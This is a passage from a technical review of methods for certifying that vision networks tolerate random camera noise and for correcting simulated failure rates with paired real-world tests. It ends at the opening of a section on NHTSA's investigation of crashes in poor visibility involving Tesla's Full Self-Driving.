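(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. If the failure probability were any larger, the chance of at least one failure in n draws would have been more than 95 per cent. After a million draws without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3 in a million. If the network fails once, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and if it fails twice, to 6.3/n.

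This calculation works for any network, any image size and any noise distribution that a computer can sample from, including heavy-tailed ones. But adding a million noise patterns to one image gives a bound for that image only. A bound for a whole kind of scene requires a new, randomly chosen image for each noise pattern.

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, use the network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its score for a chosen wrong class. A negative margin means that the network prefers the wrong class. They draw N noisy copies of one image and find the smallest margin. If it isn't negative, and if

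N ≥ (2/p)·(ln(1/α) + 1)

then the network makes that particular mistake with a probability of at most p. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most α. At 95 per cent confidence this takes about 8/p draws, whereas the direct calculation needs only 3/p. The difference arises because Anderson and Sojoudi take their formula from a general theorem about optimisation, which is looser than necessary here. However, the smallest margin also tells the developer how close the network came to an error. To rule out every wrong class at once, the developer can check all the margins on the same draws.

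The noise distribution can have any shape, but the developer has to know it. The companion paper, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020), assumes the distribution is "known or sufficiently well-modeled".

### Calculating the failure probability

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound instead of sampling one. They start from existing methods for worst-case changes, which find a simple linear function that never exceeds the margin g(x) as long as no pixel changes by more than b:

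g(x) ≥ A·x + d

A contains one weight for each pixel, and d is a constant. The network can make the mistake only if the linear function is zero or negative, so the probability of that is an upper bound on the failure probability. It is fairly easy to calculate, because the linear function is just a weighted sum of pixel values. If the pixel errors are independent, symmetric and never larger than b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

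P(failure) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2b²‖A‖²))

where μ is the linear function's value for the clean image, which has to be positive, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the noise is Gaussian, the weighted sum is Gaussian too, and its probability of falling below zero follows from the normal distribution. The Gaussian version also allows correlated errors, such as those that demosaicing creates.

Random noise gets a better bound than worst-case changes because its errors mostly cancel. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and each pixel can change by at most b. The most harmful change lowers the linear function by 784b. If the errors are instead independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality shows that they lower it by more than 120b at most about once in 10,000 draws. If the linear function stayed the same, the network could therefore tolerate random errors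 about 6.5 times as large as worst-case ones.

In practice, the linear function becomes less accurate as b grows, and the gains were much smaller. Weng and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With the better of two ways to derive the linear function, they could certify noise 34 to 79 per cent larger on MNIST and 11 to 16 per cent larger on CIFAR-10 if they accepted a failure probability of 0.01 per cent. The largest certified error on the deepest CIFAR-10 network was 0.0021, which is about half of one step in an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

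Anderson and Sojoudi compared their sampling method with PROVEN on MNIST. The table gives the largest pixel error each method could certify, averaged over ten images, for uniform noise and a permitted failure probability of 0.1 per cent.

| Hidden layers of 1,024 units | Worst-case changes | Random noise, PROVEN | Random noise, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.645 |
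| 4 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 |

On networks with four hidden layers, the sampling method certified noise 44 times as strong as PROVEN did. Both methods were tested on the same networks, so PROVEN's low figures reflect how loose its linear function is on deep networks. The worst-case figures are also only the largest changes that a conservative method could prove harmless, so they make the difference between random and worst-case changes look larger than it is.

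PROVEN's Gaussian version also has a gap, because Gaussian errors have no maximum and the linear function is valid only for errors up to b. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the standard deviation to b/3, which keeps a given pixel within the limit 99.7 per cent of the time. But if the pixels' errors are independent, all 784 pixels of a digit stay within it in only 12 per cent of noisy images, and the proof doesn't cover the rest. To raise that to 99.99 per cent, b would have to be about 5.3 standard deviations, and far more if the noise had a heavy tail. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) describes PROVEN's guarantees as limited to bounded noise that is Gaussian or sub-Gaussian (with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's).

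Newer methods produce tighter bounds. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) addresses a major source of looseness, the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input could have either sign, a single linear function has to allow for both, which loosens the bound. BaB-prob splits the problem at such a unit into a positive case and a negative case, bounds the probability of success in each and adds the results. It keeps splitting until the total shows whether the network meets the required probability.

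Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks keep the right answer under slight Gaussian noise at least 95 per cent of the time, with a limit of two minutes per image. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 units, their method, BaB-prob, settled every case, compared with 23 per cent for PROVEN. On their largest CIFAR-10 network, BaB-prob settled 33 per cent and PROVEN 3 per cent. A network can pass this test and still fail on one in twenty noisy copies of an image. To save time, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by sampling, so the certificates have a small chance of being wrong, nearly always below 1 in 10,000.

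In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the space of possible inputs into boxes. They prove that the network is safe throughout some boxes and unsafe throughout others, and calculate the probability that a Gaussian input lands in each. The safe boxes give a lower limit for the probability of a safe output, and the unsafe boxes give an upper limit.

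For one five-input network in an aircraft collision avoidance system, the limits on the probability of safe behaviour were 98.5 and 100 per cent. For a rocket landing controller with nine inputs, the limits were 8 to 65 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the work can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and splitting each input's range in half once would create 2^150,528 boxes. For a full-sized vision network, sampling is usually the only practical way to bound the probability of failure under random noise.

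### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing protects against adversarial perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe how it works. The software makes many copies of an incoming image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability p_A, the answer provably stays the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

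R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes the image by an amount of length L. All the noisy copies shift by the same amount, and some of them may end up where the network gives a different answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible network for this shift has a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the shift. For that network, the probability of the original class falls to

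Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ)

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over copies with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the underlying classifier assigns a class to these noisy copies with probability p_A, that probability stays above one half, and the class still wins the vote, after any change to the image whose L2 norm L is less than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius R is 1.16.

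The developer has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies, which limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the 3/n rule gives a p_A of at least 0.99997, so R cannot exceed about 4.0σ.

The table shows how well this worked on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the approximate share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

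| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without a required radius | Smoothing noise, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

The defender's software draws the smoothing noise from an exact Gaussian distribution, independently of the camera. Camera noise is part of the change to the image, and the total length of that change must stay below R. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 therefore doesn't certify that the classifier can handle camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover a product that runs the network once per frame to save time.

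The developer doesn't need a model of the camera noise. The certificate covers heavy tails, stripes and defects if the total length of the change they make to the image is less than R, the certified radius. By Cohen and colleagues' figures, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps in one pixel value, 25 steps in each of 100 values or 8 steps in each of 1,000.

### Why camera noise exceeds most certified radii

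Noise that is barely visible can still be long, because it affects every pixel. If each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps of an 8-bit image, the length of the noise is about

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9

The length of the noise hardly varies from one pattern to another. It exceeds every radius in the table. Even at a radius of 3.0, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of only 12 per cent. For the noise to fit within a radius of 1.0, its standard deviation would have to be below 0.0026, or two thirds of an 8-bit step. Rounding the image to 8 bits alone causes errors with a length of about 0.44.

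Later methods improved the results, often by removing much of the smoothing noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a diffusion model and uses smoothing noise with σ from 1.0 to 2.0 on ImageNet. But the classifier then depends on the denoiser. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that, at larger radii, the diffusion model can estimate the noise incorrectly and make the smoothed classifier less accurate. Training the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent on MNIST.

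*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification by tracing the noise through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certified accuracies of 76 to 81 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0. However, it measures length differently, by summing the absolute changes to the colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 24.5 by this measure.

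Noise beyond the certified radius may still be harmless. The certificate covers the most damaging change of a given length, and random noise is usually far milder because it spreads over all directions. Suppose a classifier has a single flat boundary 0.5 away from the image. An attacker can cross it with a change of just over 0.5. Random noise with a length of 3.9 moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.01, so the noise would cross it only if its component in that direction exceeded 50 standard deviations.

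This reply depends on the shape of the boundary. If the network gave wrong answers beyond a distance of 0.5 in every direction, noise with a length of 3.9 would practically always cause an error. The MNIST results suggest that real networks are closer to the flat case, since some tolerated random errors many times larger than the certified worst-case ones. But the certified radius alone doesn't show which case applies. A developer concerned about camera noise rather than attackers can learn more by sampling that noise.

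### When the noise model omits a defect

A sampling bound or an analytic bound like PROVEN's is valid only for the noise distribution the developer assumed. Suppose a detector makes no mistake in a million simulated draws, each with a new scene and new noise. The developer can then state with 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most 3 times in a million under the noise model. But if one real frame in 10,000 has a defect that the model lacks, such as a burst of interference during readout, and the detector fails on every such frame, the true failure rate is at least 100 in a million, over 30 times the bound.

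More simulation wouldn't help. Ten million draws without a failure would lower the bound to 0.3 in a million, while the true rate would still be at least 100 in a million. In both cases the certificate would correctly bound the failure rate under the noise model, but it would be a mistake to present it as a bound on the failure rate in deployment.

Something similar happened to a small self-driving racing car that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ivanov and colleagues trained several controllers for the car in simulation and verified that they were safe there. On a real track, the controllers caused accidents. Metal and other reflective surfaces had deflected some of the laser beams, so the lidar readings showed gaps where there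 were none. Covering these surfaces significantly reduced the number of accidents.

Waite and colleagues then used recorded scans to train a model that predicts which beams will go missing. They added it to the simulated sensor and verified that the car could navigate safely with a program that corrects the scans. This closes the gap that the accidents revealed, but it can't rule out other effects that the recordings don't contain.

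Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for a different weakness, the limited amount of data behind a model. They studied an automatic braking system that relies on an object detector. They use labelled data to derive a range of probabilities that the detector sees an obstacle, rather than a single estimate. The calculated chance of safe braking is then, with high probability, no higher than the true one. They write that many earlier perception models lack proof that they are conservative "with respect to physical reality". They tested their method with an artificial detector and a real one in the CARLA driving simulator. A guarantee based on simulator data applies to the simulator, so a manufacturer would need data from real roads to get one for real roads.

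### Bounding the real failure rate from the simulated one

If a developer knew how much the simulated and real noise distributions differ, they could turn the simulated failure rate into a bound on the real one. Let p(n) be the probability of noise pattern n in simulation and q(n) its probability in the real camera. Let F be the set of patterns on which the network fails. The real failure rate minus the simulated one is

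Σ (q(n) − p(n)), summed over all n in F

This sum is largest if F contains exactly those patterns that are more common in reality than in simulation. Its value in that case is the total variation distance between the two distributions, TV. The same argument works in the other direction, so

|real failure rate − simulated failure rate| ≤ TV

The bound holds for every network. It still holds after image processing, because passing both kinds of noise through the same image signal processor (ISP) can reduce the distance between them but not increase it.

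The bound works well for a rare defect. If real noise matches the simulation except in one frame out of 10,000, TV is at most 0.0001, and the detector that passed a million simulated draws fails at most 103 times in a million on real frames. The developer would need to know how often the defect occurs, but not what it looks like.

Small mismatches that affect every pixel are a much bigger problem. The overlap between two distributions is Σ min(p, q), which equals 1 − TV. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so

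TV ≥ 1 − B, where B = Σ √(p·q)

The quantity 1 − B is the squared Hellinger distance. It is convenient because, if the pixels are independent, B for the whole image is the product of the values for the individual pixels. When each pixel has a squared Hellinger distance of h, an image with N pixels has

TV ≥ 1 − (1 − h)^N

Suppose the noise is Gaussian and its real standard deviation is 1 per cent larger than the simulated one. For a single pixel, h is about 0.000025 and TV is less than half a per cent. For a million pixels, (1 − h)^N is about 2 in 100 billion, so TV is practically 1. The bound then allows a real failure rate of 100 per cent even if the simulated rate is zero.

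The table gives the range in which TV must lie for a million pixels at different levels of mismatch. The upper limits come from a related inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − B²).

| Error in the standard deviation | TV is at least | TV is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.07 |

Few engineers could guarantee a match to within 0.01 per cent, and even a warmer sensor would break it. In the earlier example, where the sensor warms by 30 °C, the dark current in a short exposure stays far below the read noise. But it can still raise the standard deviation by about half a per cent, which is enough to push TV above 0.99 for a million pixels.

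TV is so large because it allows for every possible network, including one that fails exactly when the average squared noise over the whole image exceeds some threshold. With a million pixels to average, such a network could distinguish real from simulated noise almost perfectly. There is no reason to expect a pedestrian detector to behave like this. If its failures depend only on some feature of the noise, the developer can instead use the TV between the real and simulated distributions of that feature, which may be far smaller.

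For example, suppose a detector misses a distant pedestrian when the average error over a patch of 100 pixels exceeds 4.5 standard deviations of that average. If the real noise is 1 per cent stronger than the simulated noise, the average also varies 1 per cent more. The TV between the real and simulated distributions is then about 0.005 for the average, but nearly 1 for the whole image, where the two are almost perfectly distinguishable. The simulated miss rate is still nearly right, at 3.4 in a million compared with an actual rate of 4.2.

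Waite and colleagues judge their noise models on this principle. They compare the controller's output on real and simulated measurements, rather than the measurements themselves, because a model may put a disturbance in a neighbouring pixel or laser beam and still produce the same behaviour.

However, nobody can tell from the noise distributions alone that a particular network ignores the mismatch. The developer has to show this by testing, for instance with paired real and simulated captures, and the number of real frames limits how small a failure rate the test can confirm. If the detector makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent real frames, those frames alone support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, even if a million simulated draws gave a bound of 3 in a million.

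## How a few real tests can correct simulated results

A developer can test some scenes both in simulation and with a real camera, measure the simulation's average error, and use it to correct the failure rate from a much larger simulation. Unlike a bound from simulated draws alone, the corrected rate estimates the real failure rate.

### Adding a measured correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions and few measurements. They trace its simplest form to survey sampling. In a vision test, simulated results take the place of the predictions.

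Let Y be the real result for a scene (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) and f the simulated result for the same scene. The developer has both results for n paired scenes and only the simulated result for N others. The estimate of the real failure rate is

(mean of f over the N simulated scenes) + (mean of Y − f over the n paired scenes)

The two parts are independent, so their variances add:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

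The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this sum.

The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is wrong. If the true failure rate is r and the simulated rate is s, the first part averages s and the second averages r − s, so the total averages r. This requires both groups of scenes to be random samples from the same population. The developer must also finalize the simulator before using the paired results. If the developer tuned the noise model to match the paired captures, the differences would be smaller on those captures than on new ones, and the correction would be too small.

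Suppose a detector fails on 10 per cent of real scenes and 8 per cent of simulated ones, and the developer has 400 scenes with both a real and a simulated image, plus 100,000 simulated scenes. The results disagree on 4 per cent of the pairs, or 16 scenes. The detector fails only on the real image in 12 of these and only on the simulated image in the other 4. The correction is (12 − 4)/400, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 8 to 10 per cent.

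From the 400 real results alone, the variance of the estimate would be 0.10 × 0.90/400, which gives a margin of 2.9 points. With the simulation, Var(Y − f) is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.0736/100,000 + 0.0396/400) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. Without simulation, the developer would need about 900 real scenes for the same margin. The 100,000 simulated scenes would give a margin of only 0.2 points by themselves, but around the wrong figure of 8 per cent.

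### Why the simulator must fail on the same scenes

The margin shrinks only if the simulator tends to fail on the same scenes as the real system. If the failures were unrelated, with rates still at 10 and 8 per cent, the simulated and real results would disagree on 16.4 per cent of scenes, and the margin would be 4.0 points. The developer would get a smaller margin, 2.9 points, by ignoring the simulation. An unrelated simulator would not help even if its average failure rate were correct.

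Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this loss in *Sim2Val* by multiplying every simulated result by a coefficient β. With the best β, the variance is

(1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)) · Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same scenes. If ρ is zero, the best β is also zero, and the estimate is the same as without simulation. The table applies the formula to a failure rate of 10 per cent and 400 pairs, with practically unlimited simulation.

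| Correlation, ρ | Margin, percentage points | Real scenes needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 530 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 780 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 2,100 |

The correlation in the worked example is 0.76. Choosing the best β there would reduce the margin only slightly, from 1.96 to 1.91 points.

This correlation is calculated across scenes for one system, whereas those in benchmark studies are calculated across models. A simulator can rank twenty detectors in the correct order and still be poor at predicting which scenes any one of them will fail on.

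### Measured savings on robots and cars

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply prediction-powered inference to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, pairs each real trial with a simulation of the same object in the same position. It assumes the scenes are independent random samples and that scores lie between fixed limits. Its confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, unlike those from the 1.96 formula, which are accurate only for large samples.

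They tested one controller, trained to put a tomato on a plate, on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. This saved over 25 per cent of the real trials. The correlation was 0.72, and the formula for the best β would allow a saving of about half at that level. SureSim does not use β, and its stricter guarantee also widens the intervals.

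A second controller had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20 per cent. But when Badithela and colleagues left out a starting position that was difficult both in reality and in simulation, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but not which objects would cause trouble in the easier positions. Similarly, a noise simulation might help to estimate the overall failure rate because it correctly predicts more failures in dark scenes than in bright ones, but not help to estimate the rate for dark scenes alone.

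The extra simulated objects also came from a different collection than the real ones, because no large set of real objects with matching computer models exists. Badithela and colleagues removed object types with no real counterpart, but the two groups were still not samples from the same population. The guarantee therefore applied only approximately to this experiment.

Luo and colleagues report a much larger saving for driving. They used 138 real episodes at intersections, each paired with a simulation reconstructed from the car's recordings, and 781 further simulated episodes. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, and the real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. Adding the simulations cut the variance of the estimate by 83 per cent, so real driving alone would have required 807 episodes for the same precision. With 781 extra simulations, even a perfect simulator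 could have cut the variance by at most 85 per cent.

On a four-legged robot, the same method barely helped. The correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3 per cent. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. But the 50 real runs used for training could not also count towards the estimate, so its variance fell by only about 6 per cent overall.

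Luo and colleagues calculate their intervals from an estimated variance, which can be too low when there are few pairs. Badithela and colleagues checked the method by treating one simulator as reality. Their results suggest that the method's intervals can miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grows.

Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) developed a successor, *X4Val*, that does not need a matching simulation of every real test. It trains a neural network to predict real results from any related data, such as tests of older software or tests in other cities. The network's average prediction over many deployment scenes replaces the simulated average, and real tests kept out of training are used to correct it. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 per cent. The scenes used in the estimate must still come from deployment conditions, even though the training data need not.

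### Betting on real results

Simulations can also reduce the number of real tests without any pairing. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, test every possible failure rate by betting against it. For a candidate rate μ, the developer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each real test by

1 + λ·(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is a stake chosen before the test. When the wealth reaches 20, the developer rejects the candidate. The rates that remain form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

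For example, a stake of −1 against a candidate failure rate of 30 per cent is a bet that failures are rarer than that. A success multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a failure multiplies it by 0.3. If the true rate were 30 per cent, the average multiplier would be 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 would be at most 5 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 26 tests, or about 36 with a stake of −0.5.

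Chen and Weng use simulators only to set the stakes. Each simulator supplies an average and a variance, and simulators that fit the real results so far get more influence. Their companion note, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026), proves that a bad simulator can't invalidate the interval. If the candidate is the true rate, y − μ averages zero, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake. Bad stakes only widen the interval, by delaying the rejection of wrong candidates. The developer can also check the interval after every test and stop when it is narrow enough. With the 1.96 formula, stopping as soon as the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

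In tests on synthetic data and three kinds of robot, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of nine other methods, and 32 per cent narrower within the first 30 trials. The nine did not include SureSim, because it applied to only one of the tasks. Some of the nine, such as Hoeffding's inequality, produce wide intervals because they do not account for how much the results vary. For two of the robots, Chen and Weng had no matching simulator and used a collection of invented probability distributions instead, so the gain there came from good guesses about the average and spread rather than realistic simulation.

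The stakes also don't depend on which scene comes next, so the method cannot use a simulator's ability to predict individual failures. It suits a developer with few real tests and no way to pair them with simulated ones. With 400 well-matched pairs, the correction method would probably give a narrower interval.

### Estimating the gap or assuming a bound

SureSim and *Sim2Val* use paired tests to estimate the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real results. Other methods assume a limit on the gap. According to Chen and Weng, Vincent and colleagues (2024) assume a one-sided bound and add it to a limit calculated from simulation. If simulation shows a failure rate of at most 8.2 per cent and the developer assumes a gap of at most 3 percentage points, the calculated limit on the real rate is 11.2 per cent. This requires no real tests, but if the gap is actually 5 points, the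 real rate can exceed that limit however many simulations the developer runs. The bound based on total variation distance has the same weakness when engineers guess the distance between real and simulated noise.

A developer can also use real tests to bound the gap between simulation and reality. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) ran a robot from randomly chosen states, compared its movement with a model's prediction, and took the largest difference as the gap. After N trials, this value covers at least a share 1 − ε of new cases with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, so 300 trials are enough to cover at least 99 per cent of cases with 95 per cent confidence. They then tested the controller in simulation with random disturbances up to that size. The result holds only for states and commands drawn in the same way as in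 the trials.

Simulation-gap functions let the bound vary with a robot's state and the command it receives. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) uses them to bound how far a simple mathematical model can differ from the average behaviour of a detailed simulator. The method requires limits on the simulator's variance and on how quickly its behaviour changes between sampled states. It also assumes that the simulator is close to reality, so the guarantee covers the simulator, not the robot. The camera equivalent would bound the difference between a Poisson-Gaussian model and a more detailed noise simulator without taking any photographs.

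Some developers use real tests only as a general check. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes 9,726 simulated scenarios in its first set of experiments, followed by a limited number of tests with a physical vehicle. It reports that the real tests helped to calibrate the simulation and that perception became worse, as expected. This supports the direction of the simulated effect but gives no margin of error for the real failure rate.

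### Pairing captures for camera noise

The correction methods described here were tested on the behaviour of robots and cars, not on sensor noise. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also applies the paired estimator to robot manipulation. Research on the gap between simulated and real driving often concerns cameras, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) includes 56 studies of camera perception. *C-DFF* (2026) is a closer example because it pairs real street photographs from KITTI with computer-generated counterparts. It compares which parts of the scene influence a model's decisions, but to find faults in the simulator rather than to correct a failure rate.

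The experiment proposed earlier, with a fixed camera and a motionless scene, would produce suitable pairs for camera noise. Y is the detector's result on the real noisy capture, and f is its result on the clean capture with simulated noise added. People can label the objects in the clean image and reuse the labels for the noisy one.

The other simulated scenes also need clean captures, from the same population as the pairs. This may be possible for a warehouse camera pointed at shelves, but not on a road at night, where pedestrians move. Leaving out scenes with movement would change the population, and using daytime photographs would change the lighting. A beam splitter could send most of the light to one camera and a little to a second, so that both record the same moment. The developer would then have to check that the two sensors differ only in the amount of light they receive.

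Even with a perfect noise model, a detector's results on real and simulated images of the same scene will sometimes differ, because the random noise in the two images is different. Suppose a detector always fails on 5 per cent of scenes, fails half the time on another 10 per cent, and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 10 per cent. With one real and one simulated image of each scene, the results will differ on 5 per cent of scenes even though the noise model is exactly right. With 400 such pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the real and simulated failure rates is 2.2 percentage points.

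Averaging many simulations of each scene reduces the margin to 1.6 points, because only the random errors in the real capture remain. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 slightly different simulations for each real starting position. For camera noise, this would require only more computing time.

If the paired scenes come from a laboratory, the corrected failure rate applies only to that laboratory. It supports a claim about deployment only if the noisy captures are a random sample of what the product's cameras record in use. The correction then also accounts for failures from causes that affect those captures but are missing from the noise model, such as motion blur or fog.

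### Where the correction stops working

A biased sample of real scenes can cause an error larger than the stated margin. Suppose the simulated failure rate is 2 points too low on lit streets and 10 points too low on unlit ones, which make up 30 per cent of the driving. The correct adjustment is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. If all 400 pairs come from lit streets, the developer adds only 2 points and underestimates the failure rate by 2.4, which is more than the stated margin of about 2 points. Luo and colleagues note that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical scenes. A developer who photographs extra dark scenes can correct for this by weighting the results if they know how much more often they chose such scenes.

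Measuring the rate of rare failures still requires many real tests, even with simulation. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, a developer would need about 96,000 real scenes without simulation. If real and simulated results disagree on 4 scenes in 10,000, which is 40 per cent of the failure rate, as in the worked example, the developer would need about 38,000 pairs of real and simulated scenes. That is 60 per cent fewer real scenes.

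With too few pairs, the 1.96 formula can be badly misleading. Suppose interference that the noise model lacks causes an extra failure in 1 real scene out of 1,000. There is a 67 per cent chance that 400 pairs will contain no such scene. If the real and simulated results agree on all 400, the measured correction and its variance are both zero, so the formula gives only the tiny margin from the simulation. But 400 pairs with no extra real failures can only rule out extra failure rates above about 0.75 per cent. SureSim's intervals and betting certificates don't shrink like this, but they would be too wide to support a claim about rare failures.

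The correction also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. A firmware update can alter the image signal processor's denoising, and a new sensor or a hot summer can alter the noise itself. The simulated and real failure rates may then change by different amounts, so the developer needs new pairs from the new conditions to measure a new correction.

Changing the detector is less of a problem because a developer can run the new one on stored captures, whereas each new robot controller needs new physical trials. The developer must keep the stored pairs out of training, though. If they use those pairs to choose the best of many detectors, they need fresh pairs to estimate the chosen detector's failure rate.

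## What deployed cameras meet and what approval rules require

A correction measured on new cameras can become inaccurate, because the cameras stay in use for years while their sensors warm up, age and get dirty. Some of the best public evidence of these effects comes from vehicle cameras, since regulators investigate crashes and publish some of their findings. Regulators have also begun to set conditions for manufacturers that want to rely on simulation when seeking approval for an automated vehicle.

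### How noise changes in service

Engineers usually calibrate a noise model on a cool, new camera, when the sensor's noise is about as low as it will ever be. Suppose its dark current is 5 electrons per second at 25 °C. In a 1/30-second exposure, a pixel collects about 0.2 dark-current electrons, which is negligible compared with a read noise of 3 electrons. Behind a windscreen in the sun, the sensor might reach 75 °C. If dark current doubles every 6 to 8 °C, the pixel then collects 13 to 54 dark-current electrons per exposure. The camera can subtract the average but not the random variation, which has a standard deviation of 3.6 to 7.3 electrons. For a signal of 16 electrons, the pixel's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 3.2 to between 1.8 and 2.6.

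Heat usually matters little in strong sunlight, because 54 extra electrons are few compared with the thousands a pixel collects. The noise matters when a hot camera suddenly has little light, for example when a car that has been parked in the sun drives into an underground car park.

Heat also exposes defects that are hard to detect in a cool sensor. A pixel with 20 times the ordinary dark current adds only about 3 electrons per exposure at 25 °C, so engineers who map the sensor's defects in the factory could easily miss it. If its dark current doubles at the same rate, the pixel adds 250 to 1,080 electrons at 75 °C and appears as a bright dot in any dark scene.

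New hot pixels also appear throughout a camera's life, partly because cosmic radiation knocks atoms out of place in the silicon. A correction stage that compares each pixel with its neighbours can remove a single bright dot, but two defects side by side may each make the other look normal. In a 2-megapixel sensor with 100 hot pixels at random positions, there is about a 2 per cent chance that at least two touch. With 200 hot pixels the chance is nearly 8 per cent, because doubling the number of defects roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Among 100,000 such cameras on the road, the number with a touching pair would therefore rise from about 2,000 to nearly 8,000. A test on a few new units would probably not include any camera with a touching pair.

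Many sensors have a strip of pixels under a metal shield that keeps out light. Software can calculate the dark noise from this strip in every frame and check whether it is still within the calibrated range. The strip doesn't reveal defects elsewhere on the sensor, so finding those requires an occasional frame taken in darkness.

Valentina Donzella's research group sorts the influences that degrade data from a vehicle's sensors into five categories: change over time, differences between individual units, usage, interaction and the environment. In her article for AutoSens, a conference series on vehicle sensors, she counts 30 such influences for cameras and calls them all "noise factors". The term includes rain, so a supplier who claims robustness to noise factors may mean something quite different from robustness to grain. Experts from industry and universities rated environmental conditions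 such as light and precipitation the most critical, because they are unpredictable and hard to reproduce.

### Crashes in glare and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla had begun dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone.

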